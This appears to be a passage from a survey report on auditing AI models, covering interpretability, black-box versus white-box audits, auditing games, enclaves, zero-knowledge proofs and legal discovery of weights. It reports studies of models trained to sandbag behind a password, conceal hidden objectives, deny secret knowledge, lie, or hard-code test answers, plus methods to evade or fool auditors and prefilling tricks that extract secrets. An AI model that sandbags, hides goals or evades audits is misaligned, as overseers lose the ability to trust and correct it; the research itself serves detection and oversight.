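Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, showed that a defender can sometimes remove a backdoor, or limit its effect, without finding it. Their methods need only queries, not weights, but they work only when the correct answers have a suitable mathematical structure. This makes them more useful for some well-defined prediction tasks than for a chatbot.

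### The case for partial understanding

Many researchers no longer aim for a complete explanation in the near term. In December 2025, Nanda, Engels and colleagues announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that their team at Google DeepMind had moved from trying to reverse-engineer models to working directly on practical safety problems. A year later, in *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) described a similar shift at Anthropic towards research likely to help with safety within about 18 months.

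Their position is reasonable because a partial or unreliable explanation can still lead to checkable evidence. For example, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. The activation descriptions kept referring to a user whose first language wasn't English. This led Fraser-Taliente and colleagues to search the training data, where they found prompts translated into English but paired with answers still in the original language. With those examples, the finding no longer depended on the descriptions being accurate.

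The success rate for harder problems is much lower. Anthropic trained a model to have a hidden motive and asked an automated auditor to identify it. The auditor succeeded in 12% to 15% of attempts with the activation descriptions, compared with under 3% with other tools. Barez and colleagues therefore recommend using interpretability alongside tests of behaviour, so that each can catch some of the other's mistakes.

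Lindsey also argues that the alternatives are getting weaker. Investigators have relied heavily on the reasoning that models write out before they answer, but Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. When it does this, the activations may be the only record of how it reached its answer.

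## Whether an audit needs the weights

Interpretability is slow and expensive, so auditors have little reason to insist on access to a model's internals if they can reach the same conclusions by querying it. Casper and colleagues argued in 2024 that queries alone aren't enough. Later experiments support them for some kinds of failure, but in other cases auditors who only queried the model did as well as or better than those with access to its internals.

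### The argument and its critics

Reduced to its steps, the argument runs as follows:

1. A rigorous audit has to find failures that are rare or that someone has concealed.
2. Queries alone miss many of these failures.
3. Access to the model's internals lets an auditor find more of them.
4. So a rigorous audit needs access to the internals.

Not every audit needs the weights. An auditor may only want to measure something common, such as whether a hiring tool favours men over women, and can do that from the tool's ordinary outputs. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* says that many failures appear only after release, as the users and the data change, so an examination before launch would miss them however thorough it was.

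Casper and colleagues argue that a hiring tool can pass a simple statistical test for discrimination and still reason in a biased way. A developer who knows the test can adjust the outputs for the test cases alone. Volkswagen did something similar with its diesel cars, which ran cleanly during emissions tests but not on the road. An audit therefore needs the weights whenever the audited company might have something to hide, and an auditor can seldom rule that out in advance.

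The argument for the second premise is that a model accepts too many inputs for anyone to try them all. An auditor can prove that a failure exists with a single query, but cannot rule out failures with any finite number of queries without making further assumptions. In the earlier lender example, 10,000 ordinary applications failed to reveal the backdoor. The results also depend on which questions the auditor thinks to ask.

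Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, regard black-box access, which lets an auditor query the model, as the minimum for an informative audit. They say an auditor can use queries to run the same tests on models of any architecture and to look for problems before they harm anyone, with less risk to the provider's secrets. The results also show how the system would really behave, which an explanation of its weights is not guaranteed to do.

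Casper and colleagues concede that some black-box attacks on language models rival white-box ones, and that prompts written by people are among the most effective attacks. But they argue that the two approaches find different failures, as the gibberish strings from gradient searches show. Cen and Alur leave open which audits need more than queries, so the two papers disagree less than they first appear to.

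The third premise is a claim about results, so researchers can test it.

### Auditing games

In an auditing game, one team trains a secret into a model and other people, who don't know the secret, try to find it. In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model to exploit flaws in the way its training scored answers, and also trained it to conceal this objective. Three of four teams found the objective, according to Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*. The team that had only an API failed, while access to the weights and the training data led to success, as Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) note in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*

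This result best fits the argument of Casper and colleagues, but it doesn't isolate the value of the weights. Access to the training data, which is outside-the-box access, may have mattered as much or more. With only four teams, the outcome could also depend partly on who was on them. The game included no problem-free models, so it didn't test whether the teams would have raised false alarms.

Full access doesn't ensure success either. Bricken, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, had an AI system play the same game with chat, data analysis and interpretability tools. It found the objective in 13% of attempts, often because it had settled on a wrong idea early. When the researchers used more computing power to run many copies in parallel and pooled their findings, the success rate rose to 42% with no change in access.

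Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, set a harder test that included innocent models. A model sandbags when it scores below its true ability on a test, which could hide a dangerous skill. A red team of three or four people prepared five versions of Llama 3.3 70B. Two of them underperformed on some tests unless the prompt contained a password, which had to raise their scores by at least 10 percentage points. The other three were innocent, but the red team could give them odd habits, such as switching languages or overusing double negatives. A blue team of similar size had to work out which models were sandbagging.

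In the first phase, the blue team had 160 person-hours and could read transcripts, try different prompts and apply deception probes to the activations. It classified one of the five models correctly, accusing all three innocent models of sandbagging and missing one of the two sandbaggers. Tossing a coin for each model would have given 2.5 correct answers on average.

The blue team had relied heavily on transcripts and prompts, and the innocent models' odd habits looked suspicious. Queries were unreliable for identifying the sandbaggers because the red team had trained those models to imitate a genuinely weaker one. The probes did better, correctly indicating deception in one sandbagger across many tests, but the double negatives also triggered them, and the blue team found the readings hard to trust.

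In the second phase, the blue team had another 80 person-hours and could train the models on up to 16 worked answers. Training on a single correct answer restored a sandbagger's full performance, which exposed the one the team had missed. But the same training sometimes also improved models that were not sandbagging, and the team's final score was only two out of five. Taylor and colleagues therefore recommend this kind of training for removing sandbagging, but are less confident in using it for detection.

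The game supports the third premise, with two reservations. First, being able to train the models helped more than being able to read their activations, and a provider can offer training through an API without releasing any weights, as OpenAI did for GPT-3.5. Second, sandbagging that depends on a password may be easier to undo than sandbagging that a model develops another way.

Auditors do much better when a model doesn't try to hide. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) tested Anthropic's pre-release audit on three models trained to sabotage the company but not to hide the sabotage. A person working with an automated auditor identified all three and did not accuse either of the two innocent models.

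### Experiments in which queries did better

In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained models to use a piece of knowledge but deny having it. One gave hints about a secret word, another obeyed coded instructions, and a third tailored its advice to the user's gender while denying that it knew the gender. A small AI auditor then tried to guess each model's secret using various tools.

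White-box tools helped consistently, but the most effective tools were black-box. The best was prefilling, in which the auditor writes the start of the model's answer, such as "My secret is:", and lets the model continue. Another was to have the model write the user's next message. A model that has learned to withhold a secret when answering questions may still reveal it when writing as the user.

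*AuditBench* is a much larger comparison. Sheshadri and colleagues gave each copy of Llama 3.3 70B one of 14 behaviours, such as constant flattery or a bias towards Russia's interests, and trained it not to admit the behaviour. They used two ways of teaching each behaviour and two of teaching concealment, which made 56 models. The auditor, Claude Haiku 4.5, investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It ended each attempt with ten guesses, and the attempt succeeded if any guess was right.

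The auditor succeeded in 35.5% of attempts with ordinary chat. The best tool, which was black-box, raised this to 58.0%. It used a second AI model to write many varied passages for the target to continue as plain text, outside the usual chat format. Without the second model, the technique was no better than chat.

White-box tools raised the auditor's success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest group of models to audit, but lowered it by almost four points on models trained more thoroughly in concealment. With one tool, which pushed the target's activations towards honesty, the success rate fell to 22.3% because the targets often admitted to faults they didn't have and the auditor followed false leads.

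In some cases the white-box tools did much better than chat. For one model that was biased against AI regulation, chat found the bias in 1 of 16 attempts, a tool that lists active features found it in 8, and a tool that describes activations in words found it in 14, though the best black-box tools found it in 15. For another model, which gave Anthropic's researchers nothing but praise, no white-box tool helped, but having the model write the user's messages revealed the behaviour in almost every attempt.

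These results depend on the auditor's skill as well as the level of access. One target cheated at programming tasks by writing the expected test answers into its code. A white-box tool showed features related to the format of programming contests, but the auditor asked general questions about coding and missed the cheating. A more capable auditor might have followed the clue.

Neither study shows that an ordinary customer's access is enough. Cywiński and colleagues point out that some of their black-box methods, such as having the model continue a half-written user message, require more access than a standard API gives. An auditor would need the provider's permission to use them on a closed model, but the provider would not have to reveal any weights or activations.

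In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) tested whether white-box tools reveal anything that an auditor couldn't learn by questioning the model. They trained 720 small models, each to make yes-or-no decisions by a hidden rule that used between one and four of ten listed facts. For example, a model might decide whether to break a safety policy based on the level of oversight, whether logging was on and the estimated risk. A third of the models gave a true explanation of their rule, a third gave none, and a third gave a false one based on other facts. The auditor saw ten decisions and had to predict 90 more.

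When the models gave honest explanations, asking them worked at least as well as any white-box tool. When the explanations were missing or false, gradient-based tools improved prediction accuracy by 3 to 5 percentage points. Tools based on features and circuits gave no reliable benefit, mostly detecting which facts were in the input rather than which ones affected the decision.

Zhong and colleagues also prove a limit on how much any internal reading can help. For an auditor who makes the best possible use of all the evidence,

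gain in accuracy ≤ √(*I* / 2),

where *I* is the information that the reading adds about the model's next decision, beyond what the auditor already knows from the queries and the model's explanation. It is measured in nats, each worth about 1.44 bits. If the reading only repeats what the model has said, *I* is zero and so is the gain. If *I* is 0.005 nats, accuracy can rise by at most 5 percentage points.

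*AuditBench* and *How to train your model organism* (2026) both found that the value of internal access also varies with the fault. The second paper describes audits of models with planted biases in a clinical setting. All three white-box tools in that study helped uncover racial bias, but one made age bias harder to find. Auditors with only black-box access did best on models that mentioned the bias in their answers.

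Researchers planted the faults in all these experiments, and *Would this change your answer?* (2026) warns that the results may not carry over to faults that arise naturally. Sheshadri and colleagues think planted faults may be easier to find, because narrow fine-tuning changes a small and recognisable part of the model. If so, the white-box tools did poorly even on the easier faults. When a model misleads people about its reasons or hides its abilities, the experiments support the third premise, but even then the gains were modest.

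### Access, queries and computing power

An audit may not need internal access even if it helps, because an auditor might do as well with more queries or more computing power. Goyal and colleagues tested this in November 2026 by varying all three. They trained small neural networks to act as auditors, using examples with known answers, and measured how well each one did with a given level of access, number of queries and network size, which stood in for computing power.

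| | Fairness | Manipulated answers | Lies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question for the auditor | How differently does the model treat two groups on average? | Did the developer report the model's answer to a different input? | Is the model's reply a lie? |
| Models audited | 1,650 small classifiers | 1,500 small classifiers | 4 language models with 24 to 72 billion weights |
| Queries | Between 4 and 100 for each estimate | At most 1,400 for each model | Between 100 and 3,000 replies from each model |
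| Weights in the auditing network | 500 to 200,000 | 500 to 100,000 | About 1,200 to 30,000 |

At the lowest level of access, the auditor saw only the model's output. The next level added the logits or log-probabilities. Each further level added the activations of one more hidden layer, starting with the layer nearest the output. Combinations of resources that gave equally good audits lie on a curve. Where the curve slopes, an auditor can trade some of one resource for more of another without changing the quality of the audit.

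To audit fairness, the auditor had to estimate the difference between the model's average predictions for two groups. If a lender's model approves 60% of men and 45% of women, the difference is 0.15. More queries reduced the average error of the estimate by 0.04 to 0.10, as long as the auditing network was reasonably large, and a larger network reduced it by 0.02 to 0.10. More access to the model reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03.

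The number of queries matters here because the gap between groups is the difference between two average outputs, and averages from a few cases are unreliable. If a model approves about half of each group and an auditor counts approvals, the typical error in the gap is about 0.5 with two queries per group, 0.1 with 50, and 0.01 with about 5,000. Activations add little because the gap is calculated from outputs alone.

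The second task imitated a dishonest developer who receives one input but reports the model's response to another. Goyal and colleagues made the substitution hard to spot by choosing a similar input with the opposite answer and an equally confident score. An auditor that saw only the answers did no better than chance (an AUC of about 0.50), no matter how many queries or how much computing power it had.

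Access was decisive in this task. Seeing the logit raised the AUC by an average of 0.08, seeing the hidden layer nearest the output raised it by 0.06, and seeing the layer nearest the input raised it by 0.05. The middle layer added almost nothing. More queries helped, up to about 100 per model, but only when the auditor could see more than the answer. A larger network rarely helped.

Suppose an auditor sends the inputs 2 and 1 to the nine-weight network, but the developer returns the output for 1 and 3. The auditor receives 3 instead of 0.5, and neither number looks wrong. If the developer also has to report the activations, they will be 0 and 2 instead of 0.5 and 0. The layer nearest the input keeps the most information about the input, so a mismatch is easiest to see there.

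An auditor who had the weights of the model in use could run the same input and compare the results. Goyal and colleagues didn't test this, since their highest level of access was to activations. Their detectors' average gains add up to an AUC of about 0.69, so even with every layer visible, the typical detector would rank a manipulated answer above an honest one only about 69% of the time.

In the third task, the language models had answered true-or-false questions, sometimes under instructions to deceive. The auditor was given the question and the reply but not the instructions. Adding the activations of the hidden layer nearest the output raised the AUC by 0.13 on average, and each further layer added 0.01 or less. Access to one layer's activations, which counts as grey-box access, would therefore give an auditor nearly all the benefit.

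More examples could partly make up for missing access.

| Replies available for training | AUC without hidden layers | AUC with one hidden layer |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | About 0.73 | 0.92 |
| 3,000 | 0.90 | 0.98 |

Giving auditors thirty times as many examples therefore helped almost as much as giving them access to one hidden layer. The trade-off between examples and access depended on the model. Using only the text of the replies, auditors reached an AUC of 0.91 on Google's Gemma but 0.78 on a model from the French company Mistral. Full access added 0.08 for Gemma and 0.21 for Mistral's model, though extra examples could also close the gap for Mistral's model. A rule about how much access an audit needs could therefore be wrong for other models if it were based on tests of only one.

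The detectors were much worse at recognising kinds of lie they hadn't seen in training. With full access and the most examples, the average AUC fell from 0.99 to 0.67. For lies in which a model changed its usual answer because the user seemed to intend harm, the AUC fell to about 0.5 on two of the models. More examples often made the detectors worse at this, and more access did too for some lies, probably because the auditor learned the peculiarities of one type of lie. Natarajan and colleagues had a similar difficulty with deception probes. Access therefore helps most when the auditor already knows what kind of lie to look for.

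Goyal and colleagues conclude that auditing rules should specify access, data and computing power together for each purpose. This follows from their results, which are less informative about how much of each a real audit needs. The classifiers in the first two tasks had only five inputs, and many of the published comparisons use the best of 64 runs. The auditors couldn't choose their next question based on the last answer, search with gradients, fine-tune the model or read its training data. Casper and colleagues value these abilities most, so the experiment tests only part of their argument.

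### What outside evaluators receive

Most outside evaluators cannot choose between these resources. The two main surveys of evaluators' access, by Brundage and colleagues and by Charnock and colleagues (both January 2026), describe it as usually black-box and brief. Evaluators of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Sonnet 4.5 had about a week with each model. Under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, at least 20 working days is considered appropriate for most evaluations. According to Charnock and colleagues, evaluators with one to three weeks can run existing tests and find obvious problems, but they usually lack the time to design new tests or repeat ones that failed.

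Evaluators also depend on what companies tell them. OpenAI told METR, an American organisation that evaluates AI models, that METR's findings didn't contradict OpenAI's internal results. The statement was useful, but METR couldn't check it without seeing those results. Brundage and colleagues add that evaluators given non-public information usually work under individual contracts whose terms are rarely public, and that developers can influence the timing and scope of an evaluation and what the evaluators publish.

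Charnock and colleagues report that a few recent evaluations gave evaluators more access, including the model's written reasoning, and more time. Black-box access can also include things no customer gets, such as a version of the model without safety training or the ability to switch off the filters. These let an evaluator measure what the model can do without access to its internals. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* lists grey-box access as typical for trusted outside auditors, which is more access than either survey suggests.

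By late 2026, companies and researchers were discussing embedded evaluators, who work inside a company with much greater access. Goyal and colleagues see a choice between a few embedded evaluators and a larger number of outsiders who are more independent but see less. Greater access was still far from routine. The outside investigators of a serious incident at OpenAI that summer could not query the main model involved.

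### What each level of access can establish

Charnock and colleagues propose three levels of access, which combine access to the model with information about it. The conclusions in the last column follow from the methods available at each level.

| Level | What the evaluator gets | When it might suit | What the evaluator can conclude |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Black-box access and minimal information | A minor update or a low-risk model | The model can do a certain thing, or a safeguard failed on a certain input |
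| 2 | Grey-box access and substantial information | A large jump in ability | How likely a behaviour is, and what the model can do once fine-tuning has removed its refusals |
| 3 | White-box access and comprehensive information | A step change in ability, or a launch that depends on the result | Where in the model a failure arises, and whether the company's own tests support its claims |

The three-token example shows the difference between the first two levels. The model continues "The cat sat on the" with "moon" 3.5% of the time. An evaluator who sees the probabilities can learn this from a single query, while one who sees only the chosen word needs about 85 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing "moon" at least once. For a dangerous reply with a probability of one in 10,000, the second evaluator would need about 30,000 attempts for the same chance.

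An evaluator can't conclude at any level that a leading model has no dangerous failures. Black-box tests can't cover every input, and white-box methods can't rule out a deliberately hidden backdoor. At the third level, an evaluator can at most give stronger evidence that a particular failure is absent. Casper and colleagues call internal access necessary but not sufficient for rigour, and warn that a weak audit can do harm by giving the public false confidence.

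An evaluator with the weights may still have to take the company's word for other things, such as how it uses the model internally or whether it has disclosed all its test results. Brundage and colleagues therefore grade audits on four levels, according to how little they rely on the company's statements. The first level describes the best current practice. The second, their near-term goal for the leading companies, requires more non-public information and an examination of the whole company as well as its models. They consider the third and fourth levels not yet feasible, and only a fourth-level audit could rule out significant deception by the company.

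## Inspecting weights without handing them over

An auditor can examine a model's weights without owning a copy of them. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can run any analysis on it without asking permission. The provider of a closed model has good reason to refuse to give out copies, since it could never be sure of getting them all back. But it can let auditors run their analyses on a copy that it keeps, and take away only the results. It can also send an auditor a cryptographic proof of some fact about the model, such as which answer it gave to a question, without showing the auditor the model.

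### Working inside the company

The simplest arrangement is for auditors to inspect the weights on site. Casper and colleagues propose secure rooms at the provider's offices, where auditors could use any white-box tool while the weights stay on the provider's machines. They cite the International Atomic Energy Agency, which has more than 300 inspectors from about 80 countries who visit nuclear sites in person. Courts can order similar inspections in lawsuits. Charnock and colleagues list safeguards that other industries use for such visits, including escorts, accounts that expire automatically and a log of every file a visitor opens.

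Auditors on the premises can also use the provider's computers, and few could afford enough processors of their own to run a leading model. But they depend on the provider for their tools and working hours, and have to trust that the model they are inspecting is the one customers use.

Embedded evaluators stay longer and can see more of the company. In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had started giving a METR team employee-like access and that METR would publish its risk assessments. Anthropic was also working with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and the consulting firm Accenture. Employee-like access does not necessarily include the weights, since a careful company would keep them from most of its own staff. Its main advantage is that evaluators can question employees, read internal test results and follow which versions of a model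 the company trains and releases.

### Remote interfaces

A provider can also build an interface that runs an auditor's analyses on the model and returns the results. Casper and colleagues call this "de facto white-box" access if auditors can run any process on the weights but can't copy them. OpenAI's fine-tuning service for GPT-3.5 was a narrow example. In another proposed design, auditors develop their tests on a mock model and mock data supplied by the provider, which then runs the tests on the real model. The provider would see every test in advance, and the auditors would have to trust that the results came from the right model.

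The numbers that an interface returns can give away the weights. Suppose one returns neuron A's activation in the nine-weight network.

| Inputs | Activation of A |
|---|---|
| 2, 1 | 0.5 |
| 4, 1 | 1.5 |
| 3, 0 | 2 |

Between the first two rows, the first input rises by 2 and the activation by 1, so A's first weight is 0.5. The third row then gives a bias of 2 − 3 × 0.5 = 0.5, and the first row gives a second weight of −1. Three queries are enough, and there is no need to search for bends. If a language model's interface returned the last list of numbers together with the logits, a user could work out the last layer exactly, without the ambiguity that remained in the 2024 recovery.

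Casper and colleagues note that a small subset of the weights is probably harmless to share, while some other outputs could let an auditor reconstruct the model. A rule against sharing weights is therefore the wrong safeguard. They suggest that a provider should be able to object to a particular request and have someone else rule on it. They describe designing an interface that is both flexible and secure as an open research problem.

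### Secure enclaves

A secure enclave, or trusted execution environment, is an isolated part of a processor with encrypted memory. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) explains that even the machine's operating system can't read what is inside. The processor also computes a hash of the code and settings that the enclave loads. A hash is a short string that changes completely if the input changes at all. In a procedure called remote attestation, an outsider sends a fresh random number, and the processor returns a signed report containing that number and the hash. The signature traces back to the chip's manufacturer, and the random number prevents anyone from reusing an old report.

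*Attestable Audits* (2025) describes how to run an audit this way:

1. The provider uploads an encrypted model and the auditor uploads encrypted tests.
2. The enclave decrypts both, runs the tests and releases a single overall result.
3. It also issues a signed statement that ties the result to the hashes of the model and the tests.
4. When a customer later uses the model inside an enclave, a new statement ties the answer to the audit result.

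The auditor never sees the weights, and the provider can't train the model on the tests. Only one result is released, because a dishonest test program could otherwise print out the weights. Both sides have to trust the chip's manufacturer and the code that runs in the enclave, and a badly designed test will still give a misleading result.

The scheme's main limitation is that it can audit only small or more coarsely rounded models, so a provider that deploys a full-size model has to convince others that the result for the reduced version is a good approximation. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) adds that a leading model runs on many processors, so a report from one of them may not give an auditor enough information. Charnock and colleagues also note that the scheme is inconvenient because all parties have to be online at the same time.

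Providers have their own reasons to develop this technology. Anthropic and the security company Irregular have published a design that uses it to protect weights and customers' data. A key server controls which machines may decrypt the weights, so an outsider gains little assurance if the provider runs that server. Anthropic says it is exploring arrangements in which other organisations would check the code and run key servers independently.

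### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement about hidden weights is true without revealing them. The provider first publishes a commitment, a short string computed from the weights, such as a hash. *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* (2025) describes how the provider then sends each answer with a proof that weights matching the commitment produced it. The provider can't switch to other weights undetected, because finding a second set that matches the same commitment is computationally infeasible.

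To make a proof, software writes the model's computation as a very long list of equations between whole numbers. If every step is right, the difference between the two sides of each equation is 0, so multiplying each difference by a random number and adding the results also gives 0. If any step is wrong, the sum will almost certainly not be 0. The checker can therefore test the whole computation with a few random sums instead of repeating it.

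The largest published demonstration is FlashProve, a prototype that Anthropic released in November 2026 and described in *Progress on provable inference for large language models*. Anthropic tested it on Llama 4 Maverick, an open model from Meta with 400 billion weights. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic's FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you* that the only earlier proof for that model took 14.3 hours for 1,000 tokens. The table compares FlashProve with the older system zkLLM, the method in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026), and Sable, from Solberg's 2026 paper of the same name.

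| System | Weights in the model | Time to make a proof | Size of the proof | Do the weights stay secret? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | 7 billion | 388 seconds for one run | 0.18 MB | Yes |
| Lightweight proofs | 7 billion | About 6 milliseconds | 3.4 MB | No, each proof includes some of them |
| Sable | 32 billion | 92.5 seconds for 4,096 tokens | 141 MB | No |
| FlashProve | 400 billion | About 1 second per 110 tokens | 19 MB for 1,024 tokens | Yes |

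Each of Sable's proofs reveals a little about the weights, so a provider that used Sable to reassure auditors would gradually give its weights away. Solberg calculates that about 19,000 proofs would be enough to reconstruct a closed model.

Generating proofs is still slow. Sable takes 41 to 50 times as long as running the model, and FlashProve uses about 72 to 94 times the normal processor time. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, reports that making the commitment takes 39 minutes and covers about 16 million requests. Proving every customer's conversation would take too much computation, but proving an audit is feasible. A test of 10,000 multiple-choice questions, each 1,024 tokens long, would take one processor about 26 hours to prove. Checking the proofs at 17 seconds each would take an ordinary computer about two days.

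By default, each FlashProve proof covers only the single most probable next token, which suits multiple-choice questions. Solberg notes that FlashProve doesn't check random token choices, and that a truncated reply still passes as a shorter one. Sable covers complete replies, including the random token choices.

Both systems also require a version of the model that calculates only with whole numbers, because ordinary rounding varies with the hardware and software. The most probable token differs from the standard 16-bit model's at 7% to 9% of positions in FlashProve's version of Llama, and at about 14% in Sable's version of Qwen2.5-32B. Unless the provider serves customers the whole-number version, the proof is about a slightly different model from the one they use.

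People who rely on a zero-knowledge proof don't have to trust the provider or a chip manufacturer, but they do have to trust the software that checks the proof. Anthropic's team wrote computer-checked proofs of FlashProve's main security properties. According to Pogorelec, the team doesn't promise that the paper, the version it checked and the code that runs all match.

These systems prove which answer a model gave but don't explain why it gave it, so they can't replace a search through its activations. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) extends the approach to proofs about how a model was trained and tests it on models with up to 13 billion weights.

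### Is the inspected model the one customers use?

Hashing the weight file is the easiest way to identify a model. An inspector can record the hash during a visit and recompute it later to confirm that a file is the same. But equivalent models can have different hashes. Swapping neurons A and B in the nine-weight network changes the hash but not the outputs, as does storing the same numbers in a different file format. More importantly, the hash of a file in a secure room doesn't show which file the public servers are running.

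Attestation and proofs can tie each answer to a particular set of weights. Someone still has to confirm that the provider committed to the same weights it showed the inspector.

Outsiders without such help have to rely on statistical tests of the API's answers. There is some reason to run them, since *One Token Is Enough* (2026) cites an earlier study in which a third of the services offering Meta's Llama models deviated from the published weights. But Cai, Shi and colleagues found in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) that text-only tests work poorly when a provider rounds the weights more coarsely, substitutes another model for only some requests, or treats benchmark questions differently.

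*API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026) reports better results. Its test runs the claimed model over each reply and measures the surprise of each token, defined as its negative log-probability. In the three-token example, the average surprise is about 0.7, while "moon" has a surprise of 3.35. One "moon" is weak evidence, but a reply full of such tokens probably came from another model. Since an honest provider may use an unusual temperature, the test first finds the temperature that best fits the whole batch of replies. It then counts the replies that are still far too surprising and compares that count with what honest settings produce.

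The team tried this on 26 services that appeared to be honest, and it wrongly flagged each one at most 6.9% of the time. When another model answered 10% of requests, an audit of 200 queries caught the substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings. Two earlier tests caught none of the 10% substitutions in the settings where the team compared the methods. Each audit cost less than $0.16 in API charges.

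The test has serious weaknesses for closed models. It requires the claimed model's weights, so only the provider or an inspector with access to them could run it. In 79% to 99% of audits, it also flagged a service that openly adds its own hidden instructions, which are common in chatbots. A dishonest provider can try to recognise test questions and send them to the claimed model, so *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) recommends questions that look like ordinary traffic.

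*One Token Is Enough* identifies models without using their weights, from one-token answers such as the "random" numbers they give most often. An inspector could collect such answers from the inspected copy and later compare them with the public service's answers. But Mei and colleagues cite research showing that a provider can fake this type of fingerprint.

### If the model changes the next day

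Suppose an inspector finishes on Monday, and on Tuesday the provider fine-tunes the model and puts the new version online.

| Check | What changes on Tuesday | What the inspector can learn |
|---|---|---|
| Hash of the weight file | The new file has a new hash | Nothing, unless the provider discloses it |
| Attestation | The reports contain a new hash | That the model changed, if the enclave hashes the weights it loads |
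| Zero-knowledge proof | New answers fail against Monday's commitment | That the weights changed |
| Statistical test | Replies may become more surprising to Monday's model | Possibly nothing, if the change is small |

The closest published experiment for the last row replaced Qwen3.8-27B with the older Qwen3.6-27B. When the older model answered a quarter of requests, a test using 200 queries detected it 73% to 98% of the time in three settings but only 7% in a fourth. On Tuesday the new version answers every request, which should make it easier to detect, but a day of fine-tuning usually changes a model less than a new release does.

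None of these checks shows whether the new version is more dangerous. They can also miss updates that don't change the weights, such as a new hidden prompt or a weaker filter. And a provider can stop supplying attestations or proofs, which would be a clear warning only if it had promised to keep supplying them.

Brundage and colleagues recommend that audit findings state the conditions under which they hold and expire automatically when those conditions are no longer met. They would combine periodic audits with automated monitoring and extra reviews after major changes. Deciding which changes are major is difficult. If every update voids the audit, a provider that updates often will never have a valid one, but if the provider decides, it can call any change minor. An embedded evaluator can judge better, because they can compare the weights before and after an update and ask what the training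 was for. Charnock and colleagues also want evaluators to keep access to old versions so that others can repeat their tests.

### Leaks and control over the findings

Providers have reason to worry about leaks. Charnock and colleagues point out that an evaluator could misuse a version of the model without safeguards, or carry know-how from one company to another. But Casper and colleagues argue that employees may be a greater risk than evaluators, because competitors regularly try to recruit them.

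Auditors have reason to worry that whoever controls their access will also influence their conclusions. In October 2026, Reuters reported in *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* that Anthropic and OpenAI, concerned about trade secrets, had sought significant control over what outside evaluators could publish. Radar Digital's *OpenAI and Anthropic sought control over AI audits* (2026) reports that Anthropic acknowledged approving reports from new evaluators, and that OpenAI defended its cuts as protecting confidential information.

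A provider can influence evaluators without editing anything. Bak-Coleman (2026) argues in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* that evaluators who hope to be invited back have a reason to be lenient. He criticises AEF-1, a standard for independent evaluations, because it can't address this problem and doesn't check for pending job offers. Anthropic says evaluators shouldn't depend financially on the company they evaluate, yet it pays Accenture. One client's fees matter little to a firm of that size, but they may matter a good deal to the team doing the work. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic said pooled or government funding would be better.

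The auditors' concern seems harder to resolve. A provider can protect its weights by controlling what leaves its machines, without controlling an evaluator's conclusions. It can fairly ask to remove the model's hidden dimension or a description of its training data from a report, but not a finding that a safeguard failed. An account of how the safeguard failed is a less clear case, because it could help an attacker. Brundage and colleagues suggest publishing a summary and giving the full report to the company's board and, in some cases, to regulators. The independent referee that Casper and colleagues propose for disputes over access could also rule on what a provider may remove from a report.

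Enclaves and proofs also reduce the provider's influence, because the provider can't alter a result without invalidating the signature or the proof. But they work only for tests that an auditor can program in advance. They wouldn't suit an open-ended search like the one that traced Claude's unexpected Russian answers to faulty training data.

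## Model weights as evidence in lawsuits

American courts have made AI companies disclose source code, training data and tens of millions of chat logs to plaintiffs. But no published order in the main copyright cases has compelled a provider to hand over its weights or let the other side inspect them.

### What a court can make a company disclose

During discovery in a US federal lawsuit, each side sends the other requests for evidence. If one side refuses a request, the other can ask the court to order compliance. A magistrate judge usually decides such disputes, and the district judge in charge of the case can review the decision.

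Under Rule 26 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, the main tests are whether the requested material is relevant to a claim or defence and whether the request is proportional to the needs of the case. The requesting side doesn't have to prove its case first. In *Kadrey v. Meta*, authors wanted the datasets that Meta had used to fine-tune its Llama models. The US District Court for the Northern District of California accepted that the authors couldn't prove the datasets contained their books without having the datasets, and required them to show only that looking was worthwhile.

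Whether the weights are relevant depends on what the plaintiff claims. A rejected loan applicant who accuses a lender of using a discriminatory model can argue that the weights are relevant because they produced the decision. An author who accuses a company of copying a book for training has a weaker argument, since the training data would show the copying more directly. Plaintiffs also have to explain how the evidence they request relates to their claim. Earlier in *Kadrey*, the Northern District of California refused a request for documents about whether Meta's models could output fictional works, because the plaintiffs hadn't explained why the documents mattered.

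To judge proportionality, the court compares the likely benefit of the evidence with the burden of producing it. It also considers what is at stake, what each side can afford and whether only one side has the information. The last factor favours a plaintiff who wants a closed model's weights. Copying the weights is no great burden, since even a model with 397 billion of them fits on one ordinary hard drive. The provider's better arguments are that it could lose much of its business if the weights leaked, and that the plaintiff's expert might learn little from them. The second argument is hard to answer given the state of interpretability, unless the expert can name a specific test to run.

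A party to a lawsuit has to produce only what it possesses or controls. A lender that uses a closed model through an API has records of its own queries but doesn't have the model's weights. To get the weights, an applicant suing the lender would have to sue the provider as well, or serve it with a subpoena, which is a legal demand for evidence from someone outside the case. Courts try to limit the expense that subpoenas impose on outsiders.

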